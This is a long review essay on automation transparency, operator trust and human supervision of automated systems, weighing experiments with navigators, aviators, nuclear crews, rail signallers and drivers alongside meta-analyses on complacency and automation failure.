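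Related experiments differ on whether transparency improves accuracy. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* reports an earlier experiment in which participants directed uncrewed vehicles with help from an agent that was wrong in three of every eight missions. They performed better at higher levels of transparency, with no increase in workload or response time. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports no gain in accuracy, but people checked the automation less. Less checking saves time when the advice is good, but is hard to call a benefit when the advice is bad. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

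It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from seeing into the automation and how much from simply having more information about the task. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports an experiment comparing the two, in which additional information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation. This suggests the bar graphs would not have helped the students much without advice to evaluate. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that letting people choose how much to see, instead of giving them a fixed display, did not make them more accurate.

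### Navigators and the time it takes to read a display

The students could take up to 25 seconds over a decision and nothing happened in the meantime, whereas the traffic around a ship keeps moving while the navigator reads. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the displays of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

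Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness, but transparency offset this effect on comprehension, the second level of situation awareness. The navigators could still understand the system's reasoning in complex traffic, when a supervisor would most need to.

However, the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed the reasoning behind them. The extra time hardly matters if another ship will cross the bow in ten minutes, but if a fishing boat appears close ahead, the navigator might still be reading when it is time to turn. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to take care with transparency in time-critical work. The display could show the planned action first and the reasoning on request, though a navigator who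 needs the reasoning may not realise it in time to ask.

The navigators had to understand the system but did not have to steer the ship, so the experiment is stronger evidence about awareness than about avoiding collisions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Better awareness therefore suggests better decisions but does not guarantee them.

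The designers had also prepared the displays with unusual care. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the dissertation that includes the experiment, describes observations and interviews with 11 navigators and design workshops with five. The results may not apply to a display that an engineer assembles from whatever data the system produces.

In a second maritime study, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues found more mixed results. Adding layers of information did not improve navigators' awareness at every level. The navigators preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next, but they also tended towards passive decisions. This combination is worrying in a supervisor, because a navigator could like the display and follow the situation well but still not intervene.

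### Twenty-four Army aviators

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested transparency with 24 US Army aviators who had an average of about 2,600 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, each aviator had to respond to warning lights, tune radios, keep a drifting circle on a target and balance the fuel in two tanks, all at once. The automation could take over any of these jobs when a computer model estimated that the aviator's workload was too high.

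In the transparent condition, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would step in or hand a job back. It also gave the aviator some influence over how the automation made these decisions. In the opaque condition, the aviator had only a set of switches. Vogl and colleagues also varied the handoffs. With voluntary handoffs, the automation suggested a change and the aviator decided, and with forced handoffs, the automation made the change itself. Every aviator spent ten minutes on each of the four combinations.

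Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent panel raised workload, made multitasking and monitoring worse, and reduced comprehension and projection (the ability to anticipate what comes next). They recommended opaque displays as the default in flight. Their own averages support only part of this:

| Average over both kinds of handoff | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
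| Score for monitoring the lights | 65 | 67 |
| Comprehension, from 0 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection, from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Workload questionnaire, from 0 to 100 | 61 | 61 |

Comprehension was lower with the panel, but multitasking, monitoring and projection were better, and the aviators rated their workload the same. The confusion probably comes from the scoring. Vogl and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the performance scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload, but their discussion seems to treat a higher number as better performance. The table here removes the minus signs. Their headline statistic for workload (p = 0.002) comes from a test on ten measures combined, which can show that the two displays had different effects but not which one was better.

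The figures give a reason to doubt the recommendation to hide the automation's state from pilots, but they do not establish that transparency improves performance. One question used for the projection score asked how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which has little to do with flying. The panel gave the aviators some control as well as information, so its effects may not come from transparency alone.

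The handoffs had a clearer effect. Average comprehension was 0.84 when the aviators decided on each change and 0.64 when the automation imposed it, and their radio scores were 69 and 44 respectively. Some of the difference in comprehension is to be expected, because one question asked which jobs had recently been automatic, and people who had made the changes themselves would be more likely to remember. But knowing which jobs are one's own is an important part of supervising automation, and the aviators learned this by making the decisions.

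### Seventeen experiments and three kinds of job

Van de Merwe and colleagues' review puts the nuclear experiments beside others published up to the start of 2021. They began with 1,714 search results and ended with 17 studies that met their criteria. Nine of these were military. All of them compared less transparency with more, usually by adding further kinds of information to the same display. The results look different depending on what the participants had to do:

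| The participant's job | Studies | Performance | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the automation's proposals | 6 | Three studies found better decisions about proposals; response times varied | No change |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Generally better, but not in the third nuclear experiment | Generally lower; higher in one study |
| Only watch | 6 | Only one study measured it, and found no difference | No consistent effect |

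The last row has little evidence because participants who only watch do almost nothing that a researcher could score. Operators of highly automated systems also spend long periods mostly watching. The evidence is strongest for operators who deal with the automation every few seconds or minutes, and weakest for those who may have to act only once in months.

Only two of the studies found the feared increase in workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on a display with more symbols. In the other, participants supervised a robot that explained itself in text, and the increase came mainly from their ratings of physical demand. The researchers thought participants had counted the extra reading as physical work. Both results are signs of clutter, which designers might reduce by using fewer words or combining symbols. As the third nuclear experiment illustrates, a display can also have drawbacks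 without anyone reporting a higher workload, because operators may look at other things less.

Most of the participants were not experts. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or local residents, two used drivers, one used licensed nuclear operators, one used airline pilots, and one did not specify. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176 people. Experts may gain less from seeing how a decision aid made its calculation than students who have just learned the task, because they might have worked it out anyway. But they could instead gain more, because they know what to look for. The later experiments tested experienced navigators and aviators, but their displays and tasks differed too much from those in the student studies to show which is true.

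### Two meta-analyses that disagree

A meta-analysis combines the sizes of effects across studies, whereas counting favourable and unfavourable studies gives a small, weak result the same weight as a large, strong one. Two meta-analyses published in 2023 reached different conclusions. Sargent, Walters and Wickens, in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, found a benefit, and Tatasciore and colleagues cite this work as evidence that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without adding time or workload. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

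The two drew on different sets of studies. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023), Rajabiyazdi counts 81 studies in Sargent and colleagues' analysis. Her own search found 46 eligible experiments, all randomised and involving some uncertainty and vulnerability. Thirty measured task performance, but her main comparison used only ten. She had asked whether pooling studies that disclosed different things to people doing different jobs would be comparing "apples to bananas", and she excluded those she could not match.

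For that comparison, a study had to add one type of information about the automation and leave everything else the same. Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment would not fit, because their high-transparency display added the Recommender's calculations, its verdicts on each vehicle and the projected effects of the weather together. An analysis of single additions will find little if people need several types of information at once, but when a study adds several and performance improves, nobody can tell which one helped. Rajabiyazdi also defined comparisons with two or more additions, but the inconclusive result for the ten studies doesn't show whether those combinations work.

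The results also depend on which outcomes are measured. Accuracy of automation use covers whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice, while task performance can include speed, missed alarms or how much of a job gets done. Unlike the Recommender, the automation in the third nuclear experiment gave no advice to accept or reject, and the unfavourable result was about noticing deviations. An analysis dominated by decision aids would probably show better results for transparency than one with more supervisory tasks, even if neither contained calculation errors.

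The number of studies can also change the verdict without any disagreement about the effect. Rajabiyazdi used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect of transparency differs from one study to the next. If all the studies are about the same size, the uncertainty in the average is roughly

SE = √((τ² + v) / k)

τ is how much the true effects vary between studies, v is the variance due to chance within a study, and k is the number of studies. Suppose the average effect is 0.3 standard deviations in favour of transparency, with τ = 0.5 and v = 0.06. With ten studies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.65, which includes zero, so the analyst cannot conclude that transparency helps. With 81 studies, it runs from about 0.18 to 0.42, and the analyst reports a clear benefit.

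"Cannot conclude" doesn't mean that transparency has no effect. The larger analysis isn't necessarily right either, because adding studies of different things makes an average more precise but not more meaningful. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of her studies or checked for publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often. Many researchers had also reported their data incompletely or in a form she couldn't use.

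She distinguished the average effect of transparency from its effect in a new system. Estimating the latter requires a prediction interval, which includes the variation between studies as well as the uncertainty in their average. In the illustration, this interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 1.3 whether there are ten studies or 81. Although the average effect is positive, a little over a quarter of new transparent displays would make performance worse, so the designer would have to test a particular display with its operators to find out whether it did.

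## Does transparency build trust, and is more trust the right aim?

Designers may want operators to trust automation enough to accept it, so that good equipment doesn't stand idle. Or they may want trust to match how well the automation performs, so that operators use it where it works and step in where it doesn't. A display can help with one aim and hinder the other. If the *Royal Majesty*'s chart had shown clearly that the ship was navigating by dead reckoning, the crew would probably have trusted the chart less, and the ship might not have run aground.

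### The case for more trust

The best argument for raising trust is that operators who distrust automation may not use it, even when it would help them. Lee and See mention paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators handle four simulated tasks at once, with automation available for each. The more they used the automation, the better they scored, even though it was only 70% or 90% reliable.

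Distrust can also sustain itself. An operator who controls a pump by hand cannot see how well the automatic controller would have done, so they get no evidence that it has improved. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust doesn't fully recover when a controller becomes more reliable. A small initial difference in trust between two operators may grow, because one switches the automation on and learns to trust it while the other stays with manual control. If the automation is good, persuading the second operator to try it could be well worthwhile.

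The argument for using transparency to build trust assumes that the automation deserves more trust than it gets. Lee and See cite a case in which more trust would not have helped, because the pilots of an Airbus A320 already trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash.

Trust is an attitude of the operator, while trustworthiness is a property of the automation, so designers can increase trust without making the automation more trustworthy. In the research that Lee and See review, people trusted an interface more when it had cool colours and a balanced layout, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. These features do not improve the advice. Lee and See therefore tell designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

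### What it takes for trust to be appropriate

Lee and See assess trust by its resolution and specificity as well as its calibration. Resolution is how much trust changes when the automation's capability changes. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function, or the automation's capability at a particular moment, rather than the whole system over a long period.

An operator's trust can be well calibrated on average and still be misplaced in every situation the operator meets. For example, a collision-avoidance system might choose the right turn 95% of the time in open water and 60% of the time in a crowded harbour. A navigator who works in both equally often, and expects the system to be right about 78% of the time everywhere, has well-calibrated trust on average but trusts the system too little at sea and too much in the harbour. A colleague who expects 80% at sea and 75%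 in the harbour has noticed the difference but underestimates it, so the colleague's trust has poor resolution.

Operators' trust can be fairly specific to individual functions. In experiments with simulated plants, a fault in one controller lowered trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. But Lee and See report that trust declines gradually after a fault and recovers gradually once the fault has gone. Gradual adjustment may be adequate for a pump that wears out over months, but a ship can pass from open water into a harbour approach before the navigator's trust has adjusted.

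### Why matching the aid's reliability is not enough

Suppose an aid recommends one of two options and is right 87% of the time. An operator follows 71% of its advice, without regard to which advice is sound, and otherwise picks the other option. The operator is right after following good advice or rejecting bad advice:

0.71 × 0.87 + 0.29 × 0.13 ≈ 0.66

The operator is therefore right on about 66% of choices, much less often than the aid alone. The two percentages come from Pharmer and colleagues' account of earlier work, *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020). The assumption that people reject advice at random is only for illustration.

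It may seem that the operator should follow the aid 87% of the time, to match its reliability. That raises the result only to 77%:

| How the operator uses an aid that is right 87% of the time | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Follows 71% of its advice, at random | 66% |
| Follows 87% of its advice, at random | 77% |
| Always follows it | 87% |
| Follows 95% of its good advice and rejects 60% of its bad advice | 90% |

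An operator who knows exactly how reliable the aid is, but cannot tell its good advice from its bad, should follow it every time (if the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful). To do better, the operator has to discriminate, and the standard for this is high. With H as the share of good advice the operator accepts, F as the share of bad advice accepted and r as the aid's reliability, stepping in pays only if

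(1 − r)(1 − F) > r(1 − H)

If 87% of the advice is good, someone who wrongly rejects 5% of the good advice has to catch more than a third of the bad advice to do as well as someone who accepts all of it.

Calibration alone can't meet this standard, because it concerns how often the aid is right, not whether it is right this time. Lee and See's account allows for this through specificity, but reducing the account to a match between trust and average reliability leaves out this most useful part. The operator needs evidence about the particular recommendation. The students who used the Recommender had such evidence in the more transparent display, and they were right more often than the aid.

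### Explaining the rules and displaying confidence

Pharmer and colleagues tested two ways of giving people a better basis for following an aid. In their first experiment, 72 psychology students steered a simulated ship to avoid another in 40 short scenarios. An aid called Caskade recommended a left or right turn in 32 of them, and four of those recommendations were wrong. Caskade gave equal weight to the distance between the ships, the size of the detour and the collision regulations, which the students had learned mainly as a rule to turn right and pass behind. The students learned beforehand that Caskade considered all three factors, but not how it calculated its scores.

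In the earlier work, people tended to reject advice to turn left because it seemed to break the rule. If they know that the aid has already taken the rule into account, they have a reason to accept the advice anyway. Pharmer and colleagues found that their students followed 72% of the correct advice to turn, compared with 66% of the turn advice in the earlier work. For left turns, the figure rose from 48% to 61%. They attribute the increase to the explanation, which they count as a form of transparency.

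The comparison is weak, however, because the two groups took part in different experiments, and the students given the explanation also had a new algorithm and a scoring system that rewarded them for obeying the regulations. When Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues (2021) first described this experiment, they presented it as a test of adding the rule and the incentives to the aid. A group that used the new algorithm without the explanation would have shown how much the explanation contributed. The baseline is also uncertain, since the 2025 article elsewhere gives 63% as the earlier figure for left turns, which would mean there was no increase. The two figures may come from two experiments that Wickens and colleagues had run with different algorithms.

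The evidence that performance improved is even weaker. The article's abstract reports better performance, but its general discussion reports that ships passed at equivalent distances in the old and new experiments, and that the prediction of greater safety "was not confirmed". Pharmer and colleagues suggest that Caskade may have been only slightly better than an unaided person, in which case following it more often would change little.

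The students also followed wrong advice 68% of the time, almost as often as correct advice, so they were close to the operator in the calculation who accepts and rejects at random. If every rejection meant turning the other way, they chose the better turn about 67% of the time, compared with 87.5% for someone who always obeyed Caskade.

In the second experiment, 56 students used a version of Caskade whose turn advice was right 75% of the time, and half of them also saw a display of its confidence. The display made no significant difference to compliance, safety or trust. Students who saw it followed 61% of the wrong advice and the others followed 51%, but this difference could be due to chance.

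The confidence figures themselves may explain some of this:

| Difficulty of the problem | Confidence shown | Advice actually right | Advice followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The display compressed a range of 41 percentage points into about 15. It was too modest about easy problems, where Caskade was never wrong, and too confident about hard ones. Even on the hard problems, the advice was more likely to be right than wrong, so a low confidence figure gave the students no reason to reject it unless their own judgement was better than 59%. And both groups already followed Caskade less on harder problems, which suggests that they could sense the difficulty without the display. (One result is odd. When students rejected wrong advice, the ships passed much closer together than when they followed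 it, which makes it hard to know what "wrong" meant for safety.)

Giving reasons case by case doesn't reliably help either. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, asked people to find the one hostile ship among six by moving their own ship and watching how the others responded. An aid highlighted the most likely suspect, and half of the participants also saw the reasons for its choice. The aid made people faster and more accurate, but adding the reasons had little effect. Participants may not have read the reasons because they already had to remember how six ships had moved. Competing demands on attention could also explain why the nuclear crews noticed less about the plant when they had an agent's display to read.

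### Trust ratings and what people do

Trust only partly determines reliance, so designers cannot tell from a questionnaire alone whether operators will use a system properly. In Pharmer and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between students' trust and their compliance was between 0.45 and 0.67, which means trust accounted for about 20% to 45% of the differences in compliance. Students rated their trust at the end, so some may have trusted Caskade because following it had gone well.

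The link between trust and reliance is usually weaker than that. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed experiments that measured both trust and dependence (another word for reliance), and found that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), gives an average correlation of 0.15, or about 2% of the variation. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with only six people. Ranes and colleagues likewise found that the aviators' trust did not predict their use of automation, although 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate link. The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to use automation when their workload was high.

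These correlations compare different people, so they don't show what happens when one person's trust changes. If everyone relied on an aid 10% less after it failed, and cautious and trusting people had started from the same level of use, the correlation between trust and use could be zero even though the loss of trust changed everyone's behaviour. Lee and See cite a model that followed operators over time and accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in their reliance. Some of that success may come from habit, since people who used the automation a minute ago are probably still using it.

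Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased dependence. A company that improves its automation and surveys its operators' trust could therefore overestimate how much their behaviour has changed.

Patton questions whether calibrated trust should be a central goal if trust has so little to do with use. She still thinks trust is worth caring about, because operators who must depend on a system they distrust may feel more stress and watch it more closely, leaving less attention for their other work. In the few eye-tracking studies she found, people with more trust tended to look at the automation less (a correlation of −0.31). Looking less could relieve a busy operator, but it could also let a failure go unnoticed.

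### Rail signallers who understood their system

Most of these experiments used students who had less than an hour's experience with the automation. Researchers in Britain instead observed 21 rail signallers, all with at least five years' experience of a system that sets routes for trains automatically. Signallers can leave the system running, switch it off, or set a route themselves before it does. The system does not show which route it is about to set, so they have to predict this from experience. The researchers recorded what each signaller was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes and then gave them a questionnaire about trust.

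Signallers who intervened less than colleagues at the same workstation reported more trust in the system and were more likely to agree that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups' opinions of its competence did not differ significantly. In general, the signallers thought that it coped well with normal traffic and badly with disruption, and all but one used it anyway. Their trust seems to have depended somewhat on the situation, and they had developed it over years without much help from the display.

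The researchers concluded that understanding may matter more in real safety-critical systems than reliability or competence. But every signaller used the same system, so its actual reliability could hardly explain the differences between them, whereas laboratory experiments vary reliability on purpose. The main comparison involved only 13 people and many questions, which makes chance findings likely. It is also unclear whether understanding led signallers to intervene less, or whether those who intervened less had seen less of the system's odd behaviour. One signaller intervened far more on one day than on another at the same workstation, with no reported difference in traffic. The study did not measure whether signallers who intervened less ran the trains better.

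### What an honest display should do to trust

A transparent display gives the operator evidence about the automation, and that evidence can be unfavourable. If the tank's display shows the pump running at 14.9 litres a minute, close to its maximum of 15, the operator should have less confidence that the level will hold, even though the level is still normal. A display that raised trust in good and bad automation alike would promote the automation without helping the operator judge it.

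To test this, researchers would have to put the same kind of display on reliable and unreliable automation and see whether trust rises in the first and falls in the second. Higher trust in a single system is not enough. Tatasciore and colleagues found that students trusted the Recommender more when it was more transparent, although it was no more reliable. The extra trust would be justified if the students had become better at catching its mistakes, but they had not. It might also be justified if they had trusted the Recommender too little before. In Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment, students who saw Caskade's confidence rated their trust at 7.2 out of 10, against 8.1 for those who did not. An accurate display should lower trust in an aid that is often wrong, but this difference was not statistically significant.

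Disclosing a flaw need not reduce trust if the operator can work around it. Lee and See report that a small unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large constant one, and that people will rely on faulty automation when they know about the fault beforehand. An operator who learns that the tank's sensor always reads 5 centimetres too high can subtract 5, but should become more cautious on learning that the sensor is sometimes wrong by an unknown amount.

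Trust generally seems to depend more on the machine than on the person. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) found an average correlation of 0.41 between trust and characteristics of the automation, compared with 0.16 for characteristics of the person. If operators distrust a poor system, its designer should probably start by improving it.

Improving automation can make it harder to understand. Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs reliably, from "trustable" automation, which helps people judge when to rely on it. They think a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice. Suppose a complex aid is right 92% of the time, but its mistakes look like its good advice, so the operator always follows it and is also right 92% of the time. A simpler aid is right 85% of the time, but the operator can follow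 its reasoning, catches 80% of its mistakes and wrongly rejects 2% of its good advice. With the simpler aid, the operator is right about 95% of the time. The operator might still report more trust in the complex aid because they have seen the simpler one make so many mistakes.

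## Can a person watching automation notice that it is failing?

Real operators often catch fewer of an aid's mistakes than the 80% in the last example. They tend to miss failures that are rare and unannounced, and the display may not help them if it repeats the automation's mistake. An operator who did catch 80% would be a valuable safeguard, and many designers assume they will have one.

### Why watching is hard

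Bainbridge traced the problem to designers who regard operators as unreliable. These designers automate as much as possible and leave operators with the remaining tasks, which usually include watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a source effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Having operators copy readings into a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making the computer fail more often would give operators more to notice, but they would stop trusting it.

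If a computer considers more variables than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check in real time that its decisions follow its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for these decisions, they have little reason to rely on the operator's judgement.

An operator who notices a failure has to take control. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. Since these skills fade without use, someone who has only watched for years may control the plant like a beginner. They may also be unable to tell whether the swings on the display come from the fault or from their own corrections. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel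 for what the process was doing, but a supervisor who has to take over suddenly has no time for that.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure becomes dangerous. If it takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. Between these extremes, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised many times in a simulator. She also suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get so little practice at work.

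Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own. She cited studies of process operators to support her claims about skill, but her claim that people cannot keep watching for rare events rests on the vigilance experiments. Those experiments are unlike a control room where operators have frequent alarms and other work to do, and she accepted that frequent alarms would keep operators in practice. Her argument applies best to a plant where nothing has gone wrong for months.

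### Complacency and the automation conundrum

Human-factors researchers use "complacency" to mean checking automation too little because it has worked well so far. Checking less can be sensible, although the word suggests laziness. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, describe models of attention in which people look at a source of information according to how much they expect to gain from it and how much effort it takes. After a thousand correct readings, an operator has good reason to put that effort elsewhere. This habit works well while the automation is reliable, but it can cause the operator to miss a failure.

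Researchers call the result the automation conundrum. As automation becomes more capable and reliable, its supervisor becomes less likely to notice a failure and less able to take over. Suppose a machine fails in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and its supervisor catches 80% of the failures, so that two get through. An improved machine fails once in 1,000 tasks, but the supervisor has grown used to its success and catches 20% of its failures, so that an average of 0.8 get through.

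The improved machine is still the safer choice, but uncaught failures have fallen by only 60%, while the machine fails 90% less often. The difference arises because the supervisor now catches a smaller share of the failures. A safety engineer who assumed that the supervisor would still catch 80% would predict 0.2 uncaught failures, when the real figure is 0.8.

### The lumberjack effect

The "lumberjack effect" is the hypothesis that more automation helps in routine work but does more harm when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. In 2014, four researchers tested this hypothesis in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it had a higher level or covered a later stage of the task, such as choosing an action instead of analysing information.

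They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of +1 means that the score rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every increase.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ |
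|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload rating | 12 | −0.24 |

These averages support the lumberjack effect, but they show how consistently it appeared, not how large it was. The researchers ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so a small loss could count the same as a disastrous one. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, five found that more automation made it worse, three found practically no effect and one found an improvement. All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants. The breakdown measure also includes how well people did the job by hand afterwards, so it is better evidence of how well they took over than of whether they noticed the failure.

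The loss seemed much greater when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the average τ after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and recommended leaving operators some part in the decisions if they may have to take over. This is plausible, but there is very little evidence behind the figure. Judging from the individual results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

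### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested these predictions with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Eight crews worked through procedures under four conditions, ranging from manual work to a highly automated procedure system. While they were testing the plant's pressure relief system, a relief valve stuck open, and the procedure system could not continue. The crews were supposed to isolate the relief valve by closing another valve. Later disturbances made the stuck valve a problem again.

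Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack model predicts that it falls. They also did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance in dealing with the failure. However, in the conference slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they report that crews' ratings of how far they felt out of the loop supported the model.

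The slides also cover three other nuclear studies. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or the handling of failures, but most participants were engineers working alone. In another, automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% power. Experts identified 17 cases in which crews had probably lost touch with the process, but Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance did not occur. In the third, they tried to calculate the level of automation in six realistic scenarios from how many devices were active and for how long. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any ranking. A rule about "more automation" will be hard to apply in a plant if researchers can't agree on which of two real jobs is more automated.

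Several of the meta-analysts criticized the stuck-valve experiment. They pointed out that the valve had failed while the procedure system was working, so a better procedure system might well have helped the crews handle the failure. They also questioned the awareness measure. After each scenario, the operators had rated how important various plant readings were, and the experimenters had compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

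Eight crews are also too few to rule out a moderate loss. As a rough guide, a simple comparison of two conditions with eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.2 standard deviations or more. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios and still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). The added data make a large loss less likely in that setting, but they don't answer the objection about what had failed.

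The two bodies of evidence differ in their participants, tasks and failures. Most of the lumberjack experiments gave students fairly simple tasks, and nine of the 18 tested how people performed after the automation had broken down completely. The nuclear experiment had professional crews operate a complex plant, and the fault was in the plant rather than the automation. Trained crews may well lose less performance than students when automation fails, but an experiment with a stuck valve doesn't show that they would notice if a procedure system skipped a step without warning. To find out, researchers would have to give licensed crews a system that makes such mistakes, at several degrees of automation, and record how long the crews take to notice.

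Accidents show that professionals do miss failures. In one list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, 58% involved a loss of situation awareness from being out of the loop. But such a list leaves out flights where the crew caught the problem, so it can't show how often supervision works.

### What counts as an automation failure?

Some of this dispute comes from the word "failure". In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined it both too narrowly and too broadly. The narrow definition covers little more than the sudden loss of an automatic function. The broad one includes anything the automation does that surprises its operator, which makes it hard to design an experiment around. They used three aviation events to show what the narrow definition misses, and proposed a classification with three main categories:

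| Category | What happens | Example from the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation loses a function | The controller loses power |
| Systemic failure | The automation keeps running, but a bad input, an unforeseen condition or another component makes its actions unsuitable | The controller hides a leak by pumping harder |
| Interaction breakdown | The design leaves the operator misinformed about what the automation is doing | The controller changes mode without showing it |

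They put human slips and misunderstandings, such as accidentally switching off the automation, in a separate group. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, would go further and treat failures as events in a whole system of people and machines. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, propose a complementary classification based on the well-known division of human work into skills, rules and knowledge. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasizes the interface instead, because automation that works as designed can still contribute to an accident if the crew doesn't understand what it is doing.

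Failures in these categories differ in how easy they are to notice. A controller that loses power may set off an alarm or leave a blank screen, and the operator's main problem is what to do next. A controller that masks a leak gives the operator no such signal. Results from the first kind of failure therefore provide little evidence about the second, which is harder to detect. Other researchers sorted the failures used in driving experiments into these categories and found only two studies with a systemic failure.

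### Transparency when the advice is wrong

Gegoff and colleagues tested whether transparency helps people catch mistakes by automation they have learned to rely on. They gave 193 students and local residents 120 missions each with the Recommender, the same aid for choosing between uncrewed vehicles that Tatasciore and colleagues used. The Recommender's information was accurate in 90% of missions for about half of the participants and in 65% for the others. Within each group, half saw only the Recommender's final scores, and the other half also saw which conditions it had considered and how much each had changed the scores.

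Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the information was accurate. Those with the more transparent display accepted good advice and judged the information correctly 94% of the time, compared with 88% for the others. Their correct decisions took 13.5 seconds, compared with 18. People with the less transparent display made poorer use of good advice when the Recommender was less reliable, but those given the extra information did not.

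In a study by Gegoff and colleagues, a more transparent display did not help people reject bad advice when the Recommender was highly reliable. People with the more transparent display rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations, and people with the less transparent one rejected 67%. When the Recommender was less reliable, people with the more transparent display rejected 76%. People seem to have examined the extra information less closely when they expected the Recommender to be right, although the researchers did not track where they looked.

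The difference between 76% and 65% is weaker evidence than it may appear. It was tested one-sided, and the test of whether the effect of reliability differed between the two displays was not significant (p = 0.12). Each person also saw at most 12 missions with inaccurate information at 90% reliability, so the rejection rates are based on few decisions per person.

Participants missed about a third of the wrong advice, which is still a poor result in such favourable conditions. They knew the Recommender could be wrong, had to check its information in every mission, and learned after each one whether they had been right. An operator on a quiet night shift may have none of these advantages.

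### Cars that fail without a warning

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied silent failures in a driving simulator. The simulated car steered and controlled its own speed while the driver supervised (SAE Level 2). Each of 48 drivers met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board, and the car never prompted the driver to take over. Half drove by day and half at night.

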